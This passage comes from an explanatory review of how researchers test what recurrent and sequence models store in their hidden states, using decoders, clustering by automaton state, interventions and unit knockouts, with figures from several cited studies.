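In the twin, 51% of the decoder's output came from the newest message and 89% from the last five. These figures provide only weak evidence for a comparison, because the twin's decoder explained just 1% of the imbalance and left little signal to trace. How quickly the states lose information is better evidence. Each layer's state has eight parts, called heads. In layer 3 of the trained model, four heads take between 28 and 66 messages to lose half of their content, and the other four do so within one message. No head in the twin's corresponding layer takes more than ten messages, so training produced the slow memory.

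The same study shows how easily researchers could have missed this. They usually examine a Transformer through its residual stream, the vector that each layer receives and adds to. In this model, decoders on the residual stream explained at most 6% of the variance in order flow, volume or volatility. Even in the recurrent state, the imbalance was readable in the early layers, almost unreadable in the middle layers, and partly readable again in the next-to-last layer, at 0.16. Three kinds of non-linear decoder found the same dip. A researcher who tested only a middle layer, even with good decoders, would have reported that the model doesn't represent order flow.

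### States that stand for the same thing

For regular languages, unlike market data, we know exactly what a good model has to remember: the state of a finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed set of states. To accept strings with an even number of 1s, for example, the automaton needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages and tested whether the networks' states form clusters that match the automaton's states. For LSTMs, they joined the hidden state to the cell state, to include information that the output gate keeps out of the hidden state.

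Success at the task guarantees that the information is present. If two strings lead to different states of the smallest possible automaton, the correct answers differ for at least one continuation. A network that classifies every continuation correctly must therefore be in different states after the two strings. This does not determine how the network arranges those states.

Muškardin and colleagues scored the arrangement by its ambiguity. For a cluster $k$ and automaton states $q$, this is

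$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q} p(q|k)\,\log_{|Q|} p(q|k),$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states. Ambiguity is 0 if every vector in the cluster belongs to one automaton state, and 1 if the cluster mixes all of them equally. A cluster with 90 "even" vectors and 10 "odd" ones scores 0.47. Averaged over clusters in proportion to their size, ambiguity is the conditional entropy of the automaton state given the cluster, divided by its largest possible value.

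Logistic regression, a linear classifier, could sort the states without error in 91% of the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. The k-means algorithm, which received no labels, produced perfect clusters in 58% of the networks when allowed eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Its average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67.

Low ambiguity is easy to get with enough clusters, since a cluster with a single vector can't be ambiguous. Another clustering method beat even the linear classifiers, but it sometimes divided about 2,500 vectors into 1,500 clusters. Muškardin and colleagues accept that this weakens their case. The moderate k-means result is more informative. Clusters rarely mixed histories that the task distinguishes, but the networks often separated histories that the task treats alike. A network the researchers built by hand did the same,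 with a separate cluster for each combination of automaton state and latest symbol.

An untrained network could probably produce such clusters for an automaton that needs only the latest symbol. But when Muškardin and colleagues followed some networks through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for a simple network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. The clusters in those networks are therefore mostly learned.

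### Word categories that are missing from the embeddings

*Scaffolded input promotes atomic organization in the recurrent neural network language model* (Huebner and Willits, 2021) argues that recurrent language models fail to form states specific to single words when the text is redundant. In "the black dog jumps", both "black" and "dog" may help predict "jumps". If the two words regularly appear together, the network can split the evidence for "jumps" between them.

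To test this, they generated sentences of four words, A, X, B and Y, with 32 possible words in each place. The X-words belonged to four categories, and each Y-word could follow only X-words of its own category. In the version without redundancy, the B-words carried no information about the category, and in the version with full redundancy they indicated it perfectly. The researchers compared the vectors of pairs of words to check whether similarity could be used to identify which pairs belonged together. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Without redundancy, the X-words scored 1.0. With full redundancy, they scored about 0.78 and the B-words about 0.96.

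The vectors in this test are input embeddings, the weights that connect each word's input unit to the hidden layer, not hidden states. If every X-word has its own vector, the embeddings have lost no Shannon information about the category, and redundancy weakened only the grouping of similar words.

The category was also still available in the hidden state. In a variant where the A-words were redundant, Huebner and Willits ran the network on an A-word followed by an X-word and found that the resulting states sorted almost perfectly into the four categories. The results support the claim that the embedding of "dog" alone doesn't group it with other animals, but not the claim that the network fails to represent the category while it reads a sentence. Likewise, in an attention classifier, information about a word may be missing from that word's own state but survive in a neighbouring one.

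Redundant text need not have this effect. Networks that first learned the language without redundancy and then switched to the fully redundant one finished at 0.88 instead of 0.78. Huebner and Willits tried to get a similar benefit on five million words of speech to children by resetting every weight except the embeddings of 720 nouns partway through training. They describe the result as an improvement, but the scores in their text are lower with the reset (65.7%) than without it (66.3%). The reset made no significant difference to next-word prediction, so the network apparently predicts just as well when the evidence is spread over several words.

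### Information in a form that decoders miss

Sometimes the state being examined contains the information, but standard decoders fail to recover it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Only the final state connects reading to writing, so it has to contain the whole sequence. A GRU with 64 units repeated 97% of new sequences without error, yet neither a linear decoder nor a small non-linear one could recover the sequence from that state.

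The network stores symbols much as the binary-digit state stores coin tosses. It gives a symbol the same direction wherever it occurs and marks its position by scale, making later symbols smaller. The first symbol dominates the state, so the network can output it. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the symbol, which leaves the second one dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. It needs only 30 directions, whereas a separate direction for each symbol at each position would require 270 in a space of 64 dimensions. A decoder that received its own earlier answers, and so could remove the symbols one at a time, recovered the sequence.

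The format in which the state stores information can also change over time. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained decoders to predict from an LSTM language model's hidden states whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. A decoder trained on the states at the subject did poorly a few words later, although decoders trained on the later states worked there. Using only the first decoder would have suggested that the network lost the subject's number almost at once.

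### What an intervention adds

A decoder shows only that an outside observer could use the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change it in the state and check whether the output changes as the claim implies. If the state at "canceling" represents "flights" as plural, then changing it to singular should make the network favour "was" over "were". The change should not affect unrelated predictions. If it does, it may have just damaged the network.

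Results from the decoders that Giulianelli and colleagues trained suggested that the network uses the information they detect. From the second layer's hidden state, the decoders identified the subject's number with 90% accuracy when the network went on to prefer the right verb form, but with only 62% when it preferred the wrong one. In sentences the network got wrong, decoder accuracy fell below chance just after a misleading noun. The state probably held that noun's number instead, which would be a case of misrepresentation. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the information was gone, but with only two possible answers, reversing a decoder that scores below chance gives one that scores above it. When they used the decoders to alter the state just after the subject, the network's accuracy on the verb rose considerably, so later computation does respond to the number where the decoders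 found it.

Csordás and colleagues intervened on the hidden states of their GRUs to decide between two descriptions of how the networks store a sequence. To test the first, they searched for a separate set of directions for each position, replaced those parts of the state with the corresponding parts from another sequence, and checked whether the network produced the expected mixture of the two sequences. To test the second, they added the new symbol's vector minus the old one's to the state, scaled for the position. The table shows how often each change had exactly the predicted effect.

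| Units | Separate directions | Onion |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion description predicts the small networks' output. The intervention's success rate fell to 21% when it could no longer learn how the scale changes with position, so most of its success depends on the scaling.

### Knocking out information relays

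Removing information is a cruder test than replacing it. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, used it to check a measure based on mutual information. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 units to remember three facts for a few steps. In one task the facts were the size, direction and brightness of a moving block. For a set of units $Y_R$, with $Y_0$ the remaining units, the measure is

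$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}};Y_R\,|\,Y_0),$$

the information that the inputs, the outputs and the set share and that the remaining units don't contain. Starting from all 12 units, an algorithm repeatedly removes the unit whose removal costs the least. The units that remain longest are the "information relays" for that fact.

Hintze and colleagues then set groups of relays to zero just after the last informative input. Knocking out the relays for one fact lowered accuracy on that fact more than on the other two, in both tasks and all three kinds of network. Knocking out large groups lowered accuracy on all three facts. These effects, which they present as curves averaged over 20 networks, support their claim that the relays matter to the output.

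The relays also moved. In GRUs and LSTMs, each fact settled in certain units after about three steps. In simple networks trained to answer after a fixed delay, it passed from unit to unit at every step, so a claim such as "unit 3 represents brightness" would be true at one step and false at the next. Hintze and colleagues suggest that this drift helps explain why simple networks have difficulty with long delays. But a fact can move between units without being lost, as the chain of units that pass their values along shows. All the trained networks had reached at least 98% accuracy, and in simple networks trained with varying delays, facts also stayed in place much as they did in GRUs and LSTMs.

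### Redundancy and unfamiliar states

A knockout can miss information that the network stores twice. Suppose two units both hold +1 for a bright block and −1 for a dark one, and the output depends on the sign of their sum. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. The relay measure also misses this information, because it counts only what the remaining units don't contain, so each unit scores zero. Agreement between the measure and the knockout therefore doesn't show that a unit is unused. Knocking out the units in pairs would reveal the dependence, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the network.

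The opposite error occurs when an intervention creates a state that never arises in normal use. For example, setting the tanh unit that stores one bit to zero puts it midway between its two stable values, where a tiny input can push it towards either one. A fall in accuracy would then partly reflect how the network behaves in an unfamiliar state. Replacing the unit's value with one from another real sequence ensures that the value itself is familiar, but its combination with the values of the other units may still be new.

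Mohl and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested whether their model uses the information the decoders found. For each quantity, they subtracted the average state of the windows where it was low from the average state of those where it was high, and added multiples of the difference to the state in all 13 layers. As controls, they built 30 directions of the same length from shuffled labels. Pushing toward buying pressure raised the probability that the next message would be a buy from 0.42 at one end of the range to 0.61 at the other, while the control directions had no effect on average. For volatility, however, large pushes in the control directions also made the model's prediction of the next price less certain. Mohl and colleagues suspect that such pushes move the state into a region the model hasn't encountered. The volatility direction still had a much larger effect than the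 controls, and only pushing toward low volatility made the prediction more certain.

The effects carried over only partly when the model generated 50 messages of its own. A push toward heavy trading raised the median traded volume from 25 shares to 187. A push toward selling produced more selling but hardly moved the price, and a push toward volatility did not make prices more volatile.

An intervention may also change more than the property it is meant to change. Windows with strong buying pressure also differ from the others in whatever correlates with it, including the direction of the last few orders. The added difference includes all of these correlates, and shuffling the labels doesn't control for them. The model may therefore be responding to information about the latest orders rather than to the accumulated imbalance. One could test this by building the direction from windows whose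 latest messages match but whose earlier order flow differs. If adding this direction still changed the model's predictions, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses its long memory.

Even when a precise intervention succeeds, the form of the information can remain uncertain. In the GRUs with 1,024 units, exchanging separate directions worked every time, but the onion intervention also worked 94% of the time. Either result alone would have looked like proof that the information took the form that intervention was based on. Csordás and colleagues think the onion intervention's adjustable scales can imitate how these larger networks open and close their gates.
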